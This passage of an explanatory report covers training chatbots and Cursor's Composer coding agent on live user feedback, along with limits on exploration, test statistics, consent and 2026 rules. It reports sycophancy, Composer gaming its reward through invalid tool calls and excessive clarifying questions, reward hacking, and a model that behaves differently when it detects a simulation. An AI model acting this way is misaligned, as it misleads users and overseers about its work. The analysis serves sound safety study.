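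Rare harms are also hard to see in averages. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such users. Their ratings would hardly affect the result, and some might be favourable.

Some people sincerely defend GPT-4o, which others blame for harm. To Vima quotes a man who says the model talked him out of suicide, and reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions connected with its retirement. Altman said some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm. An average approval score can't separate these groups, so the developer has to look at what happened to particular kinds of users.

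A developer can use feedback to find faults without making it a reward. It can use complaints to choose which conversations human reviewers read, and turn past conversations into tests for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes one such test. Before release, the company took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and automatically labelled the results for safety problems. This tests a model on realistic requests without showing its replies to anyone. But only the last reply is new, so the test can't show how a conversation would develop if the new model had written every reply. OpenAI also notes that traffic changes over time and that conversations are hard to reconstruct faithfully.

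### Rewards that look past the first reaction

Immediately after the rollback, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In the fuller account, it said it would also treat personality and behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results looked good, test for sycophancy before deployment, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

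Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal advice that people regret a week later. It is less likely to reveal dependence, since someone who relies on a chatbot for company may remain satisfied for months. Rewarding long-term reactions could even make manipulation more effective, because the model would have more time to influence the person whose reactions determine its reward. Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. But the training was unstable, so this result isn't very reassuring.

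Developers also have to choose a measure of long-term benefit, and return visits are the easiest to collect. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than about time spent. According to the same post, the company still tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign of usefulness, and HH did well on daily returns.

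Commercial pressure makes such measures hard to give up. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman then asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025).

Another approach is to penalise sycophancy directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above, if every agreeing reply earned exactly 0.5 more than the others, subtracting 0.5 would keep agreement at 30%. The penalty doesn't reduce any sycophancy the model already had. Because agreement is often correct, it could also discourage replies that rightly confirm a user's belief.

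OpenAI used a related method for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

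The results on real traffic are more convincing than those on test messages, because a model can learn to do well on test messages that resemble its training prompts. But if a similar automatic grader produced both the reward and the traffic figures, some of the improvement could come from flattery that the grader doesn't recognise. As outside support, Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite psychiatrists at Stanford University who, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

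Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, partly because it had found the potential for harm hard to contain. It has since broadened its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement on tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. Those tests use deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

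Kongsilp recommends adding verified outcomes. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, this would have removed the reward for lying, because the system's records showed that the booking had failed. Chat logs don't record whether advice about drugs or loneliness helped, so finding out requires following up with the people who received it.

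## How can exploration be limited so that it harms few users?

### Approved replies and filters

A developer can let a chatbot explore only among replies that someone has approved, as NJFun did. This protects users only if every approved reply is acceptable wherever the bot might use it. "That sounds like a good plan" is harmless in a conversation about a picnic but dangerous in one about stopping medication. The list also leaves out any good reply that nobody thought of. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee and Lee, 2022) cites a compromise that starts with a small set of actions and gradually expands it.

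A language model writes its own replies, so its developer can approve kinds of reply, such as asking a question or referring the user to a doctor, but not the exact wording, which can still be harmful.

Another option is to let the model write anything and have a filter block harmful replies before users see them. Suppose an exploring model writes one harmful reply in 1,000 and the filter catches 90% of the harmful replies. Users will then see about one harmful reply in 10,000. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies, then for every million replies the model writes, it will block about 900 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones, so most of the blocked replies will be harmless.

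The 90% also applies only to the kinds of harm that the developer tested. BlenderBot 3's safety classifier, for example, let through replies that crowdworkers found inappropriate. Exploration can make a filter less effective over time, because if harmful replies earn high rewards, training will favour those the filter misses. A filter that checks one reply at a time will also miss harm that builds up over many conversations, such as dependence.

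### Keeping the total reward close to the current system's

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, limit how much reward a system may lose by exploring. They imagine a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time, and mention dialog systems as another case in which designers may fear that experiments will do more harm than good. Their condition is

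μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every t

Here μ(a_s) is the average reward of the action chosen for user s, μ₀ is the average reward of the current system's action, and α is the share of reward the developer is willing to lose. The condition has to hold after every user, so the system can't do badly at first and make up for it later.

In the parcel example, the tracking link works for 60% of customers. If α is 10%, average success must stay at or above 54%. Each customer who gets the link adds 0.06 to the margin above that minimum. Asking for the order number might never work, so the first attempt could reduce the margin by 0.54, and the bot has to serve nine customers with the link before trying it. With α at 1%, it has to serve 99. Once there is enough evidence that the new reply works for more than 54% of customers, trying it no longer reduces the margin.

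Wu and colleagues' algorithm picks the action with the highest plausible value, then checks whether the condition would still hold if the true values were at the low end of their plausible ranges. If not, it uses the current system's action. They prove that the condition holds at all times with probability 1 − δ, where the developer chooses δ. This check slows learning, and the extra reward lost is roughly proportional to 1/α, so halving α roughly doubles the loss. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

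The experiments used simple simulations with five actions. With α at 10%, the cautious algorithm eventually did nearly as well as an ordinary one. In similar simulations, *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that an ordinary algorithm broke the condition, while the fully conservative ones never did. A version that checked the condition only at set times broke it between checks. A developer who checks only weekly totals could therefore meet the target even if Monday's users got poor service.

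The basic proof assumes that each action has a stable average reward, whoever the user is. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to rewards that depend on the situation. But the guarantee always concerns the measured reward, so if users approve of flattery, a bot can satisfy the condition while its advice gets worse. Wu and colleagues also have a version for rewards set by an adversary. It gives up more reward for the same protection and still treats the reported rewards as accurate, so hostile users could keep the total high with false ratings.

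A limit on the total also doesn't control which users are harmed. If α is 10%, a bot that would have helped 600,000 people in a million conversations is allowed to fail 60,000 of them, and they could all belong to one group. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) gives an example based on driving directions, in which a standard algorithm serves a minority much worse when it also learns from the majority than when it learns from the minority alone. In a slightly different example, the majority's data helps the minority. The paper proves that no algorithm can always serve the minority as well as the better of these two ways of learning.

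However, Raghavan and colleagues also prove that this harm nearly disappears if the data are diverse enough and the system always picks the action it currently estimates to be best. Under those conditions, the system also learns almost as well as any algorithm that explores deliberately, even if it updates in small batches. The proof assumes that every feature of every choice varies somewhat at random and that rewards are a weighted sum of those features. The common questions users ask a chatbot may come close to meeting these conditions, but rare ones probably don't.

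*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that protects each user separately. The system may never recommend an action known to be worse, on average, than what the user would have chosen alone, but it can still try actions whose value is uncertain. A similar rule for chatbots would prevent ε-greedy exploration from giving users replies that have already proved worse than the chatbot's current reply.

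### Limiting how far the new policy can move

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa sends each request to one of thousands of "skills", which are small programs for tasks such as playing music or ordering goods. Kachuee and Lee trained new versions of the policy that chooses the skill, using logs from the current version. By exploration they mean any change in behavior when a new policy replaces the old one. They measure how closely the new policy π replicates the old policy π₀ on a request x:

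R(x) = 1 − ½ Σ |π(a | x) − π₀(a | x)|

The sum runs over the possible choices a. If the old policy sends a request to one skill 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, and the new policy changes this to 80% and 20%, R is 90%.

A developer can set different limits for different subjects. One of Kachuee and Lee's configurations required at least 99% replication for shopping, home automation and notifications, where mistakes are serious. The range was 90% to 97% for music and 80% to 95% for general knowledge, so the new policy had to depart from some of the old policy's choices in those subjects. During training, the program penalizes replication outside these ranges and adjusts the size of the penalty as it goes.

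In a test on about 40 million logged requests, with a 99% minimum for every subject, the method reduced violations by 76% compared with training without limits. The estimated reward fell only from 89.45 to 88.94 on a normalised scale. Some violations remained, so the method does not guarantee that the limits are met.

In a week-long live test, about three million customers got the new policy and three million kept the old one. The new policy made the same choice as the old one 99.11% of the time, but its reward, based on measures of user satisfaction, was still 0.19% higher, a small but statistically significant gain. An earlier Amazon method, tested in a separate week, made the same choice 98.13% of the time and produced no significant gain.

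These results don't show that the changes were harmless. About nine in 1,000 choices were different, and the limit doesn't depend on how much damage a different choice could do. As with a KL penalty, the old policy has to be acceptable, and small changes can add up if the developer compares each policy only with the one it replaces. After 50 updates that each replicate 99% of the previous policy's choices, the latest policy might agree with the original only half the time.

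The measure suits a system that picks its replies from a list. A chatbot rarely writes the same long reply twice, so its developer would have to compare kinds of reply, or use a KL penalty instead.

### Releasing a model in stages

Developers often start with shadow running, in which the new model gets a copy of each live conversation and writes a reply, but the user sees only the old model's reply. The new model's replies can't harm users, and developers can send them to filters and reviewers. But shadow running can't show how users would have reacted to those replies or where the conversation would have gone next.

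Next, the developer gives the new model to a small share of users, which Wu and colleagues describe as standard practice at internet companies. This limits how many people a bad model can harm, but not how severely it can harm each of them. If the results look good, the developer increases the share in steps.

An automatic rollback restores the old model if a warning sign, such as the complaint rate, crosses a threshold. This works well for common and obvious faults. If the complaint rate doubles from 2% to 4% across 10,000 daily conversations, complaints rise from about 200 to 400 a day, far more than chance would explain.

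A rarer fault is much harder to detect. Suppose the new model harms one user in 1,000 and all of them complain. Expected complaints rise from 200 to 210 a day, but the daily number already varies by about 14 in either direction. The extra complaints would take about 18 days to reach three times the normal variation, a common threshold for an alarm, and by then the model would have harmed about 180 people. If users like the harmful replies, as trial users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, complaints may never reach that threshold.

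### What can a clean test rule out?

Suppose a new model gives no harmful reply in 3,000 test conversations. If its true rate of harm were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,000. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of test conversations.

If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and explores in 1% of them, 10,000 conversations a day involve exploration. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean up to 10 harmful replies daily. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. Lower limits require many more tests:

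| Tests with no harmful reply | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful replies per day, 1% exploring | Harmful replies per day, full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 900,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 a month | 3 |

The calculation assumes that test conversations resemble real ones and that the reviewers recognise every harmful reply. If they recognise only half of them, the limits on harm double. If one of the 3,000 replies is harmful, the first limit rises from 10 a day to about 16.

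Harm is often concentrated in a small group, which makes it easy to miss. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test of 3,000 conversations would include about two such people. A model that harmed every such person would still have about a one in eight chance of passing, because the test might not include any of them.

Testing each vulnerable group separately is far more informative. If 3,000 realistic conversations with people in this group produced no harmful replies, the limit of 1 in 1,000 would apply to the group. If seven of the 10,000 exploring conversations each day were with such people, that would mean at most about one harmful reply every five months. But the developer has to know which groups to test and what their conversations look like.

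Grave harms are hard to control through an average reward. Suppose a reply that contributes to a death counts as 1,000 ordinary failures. If it happens once in a million conversations, it lowers the average as much as a fault that spoils one conversation in 1,000. In a day of exploration with 10,000 conversations, the ordinary fault would appear about ten times, but the reply that contributes to a death would have only a 1% chance of appearing. A small drop in average reward during the trial is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe.

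Delayed evidence of harm weakens all of these limits. If a harm takes 30 days to become visible, the model will have explored in 300,000 conversations before the first evidence arrives, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000 it could have given 300 harmful replies. Meanwhile, a conservative bandit may have counted the affected users' first reactions as successes and explored more as a result. Rolling the model back protects later users but doesn't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

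### Simulated users and paid testers

Developers can run large tests cheaply with simulated users, without putting anyone at risk. A developer could run 900,000 simulated conversations before release, but if they revealed no problems, that result would apply only to real users who behave like the simulated ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service requests. The agents succeeded more often with simulated users, which the paper calls an "easy mode". The simulators gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. The benchmark's automatic rewards were unrelated to how good people thought the service was, so developers who check outcomes still have to ask users about the quality of the service.

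*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the behaviour of 24 simulators and that of real users on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some things that real users do and did others that real users don't. Combining simulators with complementary strengths partly closed the gap. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* cites several studies which found that language models playing users are too predictable, cooperative and well organised.

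These errors matter for safety because they make a chatbot look better than it is. A real person in distress may write in fragments, hide the main problem or come back every night for a month. Simulators are still useful for finding faults, since a harmful reply to a simulated user is a good reason to investigate, but a lack of harmful replies is much weaker evidence that the chatbot has no faults.

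Paid testers usually have assigned tasks and little to lose if an answer is wrong. They can judge whether a reply is rude or confusing, but testing with them can't easily show what happens to someone who depends on the chatbot or acts on its medical advice. Paying people in crisis to test an unproven model would raise the same ethical problem as letting the model explore in live conversations with them.

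Volunteers who try a new model for their own purposes provide a more realistic test, but they may be more experienced or more enthusiastic than other users. They may also be less hostile, as BlenderBot 3's early users were. A trial with volunteers therefore can't rule out problems among the general public, though the people taking the risk have agreed to it.

### Is it acceptable to experiment on users?

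In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply three principles from research ethics to systems that run experiments automatically: respect people's autonomy, minimise the risk to them and distribute that risk fairly. They argue that automatic experiments carry risks of their own and have had too little attention, despite the public controversy over Facebook's experiments on its users. One difference is that researchers can describe a planned experiment to participants in advance, but an exploring chatbot may choose what to try in the middle of a conversation.

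Companies rarely ask for specific consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) explains why the developers of a system for fighting abuse on social networks did not ask for it. They couldn't predict which users the system would act on, and building a consent process would have been a large engineering task. People might have behaved differently if they had known about the study, and those who agreed might not have been typical users. The developers relied on the networks' agreement instead.

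This reasoning is less convincing for a chatbot. Anyone who opens the app could receive untested replies, so the company can ask everyone before exploration begins. If the volunteers are unrepresentative, the results are less useful, but that doesn't justify experimenting on people who would refuse. Permission to train on someone's chats also doesn't cover trying untested replies on them, which the same person may refuse.

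A 2015 post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center argues that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than following intuition and imposing version A on everyone. It calls the tendency to see risk in experiments but not in untested innovations the "A/B illusion".

The parcel example shows that caution can also leave customers without help. If the bot tries the new reply on 100 of 10,000 customers and it never works, about 60 people will miss out on help. If the new reply would work for 80% but the bot never tries it, 2,000 of every 10,000 customers will miss out until the bot changes. The case for experimenting is good when both replies are safe and nobody knows which is better. It is much weaker when a reply might cause serious harm, because the people who benefit later are not the ones who were harmed.

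Psychologists disagree about how widely the public dislikes experiments. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, define experiment aversion as rating an experiment less favourably than the options it compares. Other researchers had concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust, but Bas and colleagues point out that those researchers' own direct replication reproduced it. Straub's research on social media experiments, described in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, found that nearly 40% of users valued transparency most, more than chose any other factor, including the research's purpose and effects. A company could meet part of this demand by telling users when a chatbot is exploring, even without asking each of them for consent.

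Children and people in crisis need more protection, because they may be unable to give meaningful consent and a bad reply can do them more harm. Developers can exclude them from exploration only if they can recognise them. If a detector finds 90% of people in crisis, one in ten will still receive untested replies. The system also learns less about how to help the groups it excludes. Expert review and studies with proper consent could fill some of this gap, though more slowly.

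### Which rules apply in 2026?

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems on people before the systems go on the market. A national authority must approve the developer's testing plan, though the plan generally counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. *Article 61*, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires informed consent and lets participants withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

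Few chatbot experiments are likely to fall under these rules. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists education, employment, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the areas the rules cover. A chatbot that screens job applicants could be covered, but an ordinary assistant or companion usually wouldn't be. The rules also apply to tests before a product goes on sale, whereas most exploration would happen afterwards.

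The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an amendment that postpones the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

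American states have mostly regulated what companion chatbots may do, not how companies experiment with them. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four common themes: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and not posing as a licensed professional. As of September 2026, the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and nine more were due to take effect in 2027.

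Some of these laws restrict behavior that a system can learn when it is rewarded for engagement. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that draw minors into an emotional relationship with a companion chatbot or keep them in one. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that California's existing law had no equally strong ban.

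California has since added to its rules with a law, signed on 10 September 2026, that requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). California will also require developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). New York's law, signed in October, prohibits a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. A court could order a company that breaks it to pay damages, shut down the chatbot or destroy data.

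A company that explores with young users in these states will therefore have to keep prohibited behavior out of the replies it tries. Calling a reply an experiment is unlikely to excuse a violation. A company that can't tell which users are children may have to apply the same limits to everyone.

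## What have systems that retrain on live use every few hours shown?

The best-documented case is Composer, a coding agent from Cursor. A developer types a request, and Composer reads the project's files, runs commands and edits the code. By March 2026, Cursor was retraining it on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Cursor reports all the figures itself. They may not apply to chatbots, because programmers usually run the code they get and so find many mistakes quickly.

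The figures also predate SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor, which Cursor (2026) announced in August. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build.

### The five-hour cycle

Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that starts with the version of Composer already in use. Cursor collects billions of word pieces from users' sessions and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and tests the new version automatically, including on the company's own set of programming tasks. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

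Live training is only the last stage. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says Composer 2 started from an existing open model and was trained extensively on code and simulated tasks before it reached users. People won't use a bad model, so they won't give it feedback. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal beyond saying that the live system looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about an output.

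Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied much of the infrastructure, adds that a model can attempt a simulated task 16 or 128 times and have the attempts compared, but it gets only one attempt at a real user's request. A single success doesn't show whether the model did well or the task was easy, so live training needs very large batches. A failed live attempt also wastes a customer's time, not only computing time as in a simulation.

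Cursor wants the data to come from the current version because of the training method, which it first used live on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit as someone types. In a simplified example from Jackson and colleagues, Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, so Tab should show it. One with a 20% chance is worth −0.05, so Tab should stay silent. Training changes the weights in the direction

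∇J = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where J is the average reward, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and ∇ means the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity most. The formula makes each action more or less likely in proportion to its reward. But the average, E, has to run over actions drawn from the policy that is being changed. After one update, the stored actions come from a slightly different policy.

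Suppose a version of Composer rarely comments its code, and users more often keep the edits that do have comments. Training will then produce more comments. If Cursor kept training on the same data, the model might end up commenting every line. This would annoy users, but the old data would contain no such edits or complaints about them, so Cursor would need new data to tell when to stop.

Inverse propensity scoring could correct for the difference in theory, but it would hardly work over a coding session that can run to 50 turns. Slightly old data may be harmless, as Tang and colleagues found when they shuffled their training pairs a little, so five hours isn't a strict limit. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's data as fully or almost fully on-policy.

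### What the user trials measured

Cursor tested the retrained Composer 1.5 in an A/B test on users who let Cursor choose the model for them:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest. If the percentages are relative and 10% of requests used to end in a dissatisfied follow-up, about 9.7% do now. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, but Cursor has enough traffic that the differences are probably not due to chance.

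It is less clear that the code got better. A model can improve on all three measures by attempting less, because small, safe edits are quick to make and rarely need undoing. Tab improved partly in this way, by design. Jackson and colleagues report that the retrained version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. That is a benefit in a typing aid, but doing less could be a fault in an agent that is supposed to finish a job, and the trial results don't include how much Composer attempted.

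The measures also resemble the rewards, because part of Composer's reward comes from its edits. Stronger evidence would come from an independent check, such as having experts review a sample of the code for errors and security flaws.

### Two faults in the reward

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid tool calls. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

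Training could teach Composer to make broken calls even though the discarded examples had no effect on the weights. Suppose Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A proper attempt then earns −0.4 on average, so training makes proper attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, broken calls, which training never discourages, can become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, so a proper attempt would again be the better choice.

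The second fault was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Composer could also ask one to put off a risky edit, and it earned no penalty for code it hadn't written. The reward did nothing to discourage asking too often, so the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share. The company doesn't say exactly how, but even a small penalty for asking would partly fix the problem. If the penalty were 0.1, asking would earn more reward than editing only when the expected reward for an edit was below −0.1.

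A chatbot could easily learn the same habit. If users penalise wrong answers about their health but not suggestions to see a doctor, training will favour sending everyone to the doctor. Cursor could detect the problem by counting edits, but a health chatbot's developer would have to know how many referrals are appropriate, which is a medical question.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught. A model that exploits its reward in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a "bug report". They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is true by definition, but it doesn't cover reward hacking, in which the reward fails to capture what users want.

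Cursor's own examples give the argument only limited support. Its monitoring caught the fall in editing, and it doesn't mention user complaints in its account of the broken tool calls. Cursor has also caught cheating in simulations. For Composer 2.5, it created simulated tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it, with the program's tests as the reward. The company reports that such tasks led to unexpected reward hacking, which it evidently found without relying on customers.

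The claim that simulations miss things has better support. According to Cassano, Composer can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently there, using tricks that earn a higher reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that conversations with a simulated user did not prevent reward hacking. Nor did retraining the reward model on hacks already discovered, which is a warning for developers who plan to fix the reward one fault at a time. The paper's method, in which a judge model penalises new hacks as they appear during training, did better than the reward model alone.

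Cassano's remark also gives a reason to trust the tests between releases less. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good result on stored tasks is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

A five-hour cycle can correct a fault only if users notice it before the next update. With code, they often do. When a program crashes, the developer sees an error message within minutes and has every reason to complain. But users don't catch a security flaw in time if the program still runs. Hillel and colleagues showed that user ratings can introduce such flaws. An edit that contains one may stay in the code for years, and Cursor's measure would count that as a success. Users who can't read the code they are getting are less likely to notice faults in time.

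Advice usually doesn't meet these conditions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous and gets a calm, wrong answer will probably thank it. Companionship is worse, because the user may never see the harm as a problem. A lonely person who likes a bot that discourages other friendships will send it more messages and fewer complaints, as many people did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

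### Research systems that learn during use

Two research projects from 2026 propose faster or more general versions of the loop, and neither used real people in its experiments.

*OpenClaw-RL* trains a personal agent each time it has collected 16 new samples. A judge model reads the user's next message and scores the agent's previous reply as good, bad or neutral. If the message contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. The system then compares the probabilities the model assigns to its words with and without the hint, much as in the self-distillation of Kleine Buening and colleagues. It trains the model towards the probabilities assigned with the hint.

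Another language model played three users who worked on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The measure was the number of sessions until the agent's first reply had met the user's wishes in three consecutive sessions. When the three users shared one model, the retrained agent needed 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for two systems that keep written notes and don't change the weights. When each user had a separate model, the advantage disappeared, with 15.0 sessions compared with 15.1 for both note-keeping systems.

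The wishes were easy to detect and to satisfy superficially. For example, grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 word pieces long, whether or not it was right. The student's case is a small example of a harm that user approval can't reveal, because the disguised homework misleads the teacher, who doesn't rate that reply.

The paper reports no test of whether the agent became less safe, though it does say that misleading or malicious feedback could poison the model. Each update uses 16 samples, so one hostile user could supply an entire batch. The paper also says that a personalised model may encode private information in its weights.

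Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, do without rewards altogether. A model plays a game whose rules it hasn't been given, then writes down general lessons from a few dozen attempts. Training teaches it to act without the lessons as it would with them, by reducing

KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_teacher(y | e, x) )

where e is the list of lessons, x is the game so far, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round. The updated model then plays again and writes new lessons.

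In a game of crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, a small model won 7.3% of the time at first, 23.8% with its own lessons in the prompt and 31.1% after training on them. Training on lessons written by a larger model helped less, raising the win rate to 22.7%. Dong and colleagues suggest that these lessons may have called for strategies beyond the smaller model's abilities. This resembles Cursor's reason for preferring data from the current version, though the two systems learn quite differently.

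They also tested whether the model could still follow ordinary instructions, and it largely could. They did not test whether it became more harmful. In a game, the feedback shows whether the model has fallen into a hole. Lessons drawn from conversations might instead include that agreeing with people leads to success. The method has the advantage of writing its lessons in plain language, so a developer could read and delete such a lesson before training. The frozen teacher is only a partial safeguard, because it is replaced each round with a copy of the latest model.

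| System | How often the weights change | Source of the signal | Tests for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | About every five hours | Real users' reactions | None reported with the trial results |
| OpenClaw-RL | After every 16 samples | A judge model reading simulated users' messages | None reported |
| Online Experiential Learning | After each round of play | The model's own lessons from games | None, only a check for forgetting |

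An agent can also adapt quickly without changing its weights, by keeping notes and putting them in its prompt. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) compares the two approaches and recommends studying them together, because training can improve how an agent uses its notes. Notes have safety advantages because the developer or the user can read and delete them, and one person's notes needn't affect anyone else. OpenClaw-RL's results suggest that an agent with a single user may lose little by relying on notes, at least for simple preferences.

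### Does any general chatbot retrain this fast?

No general chatbot or companion app is publicly known to update its weights on users' reactions every few hours. In their post on Tab, Jackson and colleagues call their approach unusual and say most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labelers' judgements and release a new model every few months. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o fit that description. But the large companies don't publish full training schedules, so they may be making smaller, more frequent updates.

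The companion-app companies MiniMax and Chai both learn from user behavior, but neither is known to retrain every few hours. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes three years of work on the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye. The company noticed that people press the "regenerate" button mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, to get the moment just right. A developer who treated every press as a complaint would misread many of them. Chai uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its founder discusses the ethics of optimizing for engagement in *Blurring Reality*, a sponsored podcast.

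A faster cycle would be hard to justify in the companion-app market, because harm to users' mental health can take months to develop. In a letter to Chai published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2025), US senators asked what the company was doing to protect young users' mental health, after reports of self-harm linked to companion apps. The senators raised a concern but did not measure the harm.

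Data from live coding sessions have also been used to train a more general model, though more slowly. Canadian Lawyer's *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* reports that Grok 4.5, intended for legal and financial work as well as coding, learned from "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including users' interactions with code and tools. A mistake in a contract may not be noticed until there is a dispute, so legal and financial users will be slower than programmers to expose bad behavior the model has learned.

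### What can a developer check in five hours?

Retraining every five hours produces about 34 versions a week. Automatic tests can keep up with this pace and catch crashes, broken tool calls, sudden changes in how often the model refuses, and known kinds of harmful replies. Live monitoring can also catch a rise in complaints, and the developer can release a fix the same day.

The tests become harder to interpret. If a developer runs 20 safety tests on each version, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, then on average one will fail at every release even if nothing is wrong. Developers who respond by ignoring small declines will miss real ones too. On a test of 1,000 tasks with a 60% success rate, chance alone moves the result by about 1.5 points, which is enough to hide a real drop of half a point. If every release had such a drop, the total after a week would be about 17 points. The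 developer would see this decline by comparing each new version with a fixed one from the week before as well as with its predecessor.

Expert testers can't keep up with retraining this frequent. If a team needs a week to probe a model for manipulation, the version it started with will be out of use for most of that week. A staged release that takes several days is also too slow. The developer could have experts examine one version a month and limit how far later versions may move from it, but that gives up some of the speed.

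Harms that take longer to appear will span many versions. The delays here are only illustrative:

| Problem | Time before anyone notices | New versions released by then |
|---|---|---|
| A broken tool call | Minutes | 0 |
| A bug that the program's own tests miss | 3 days | 14 |
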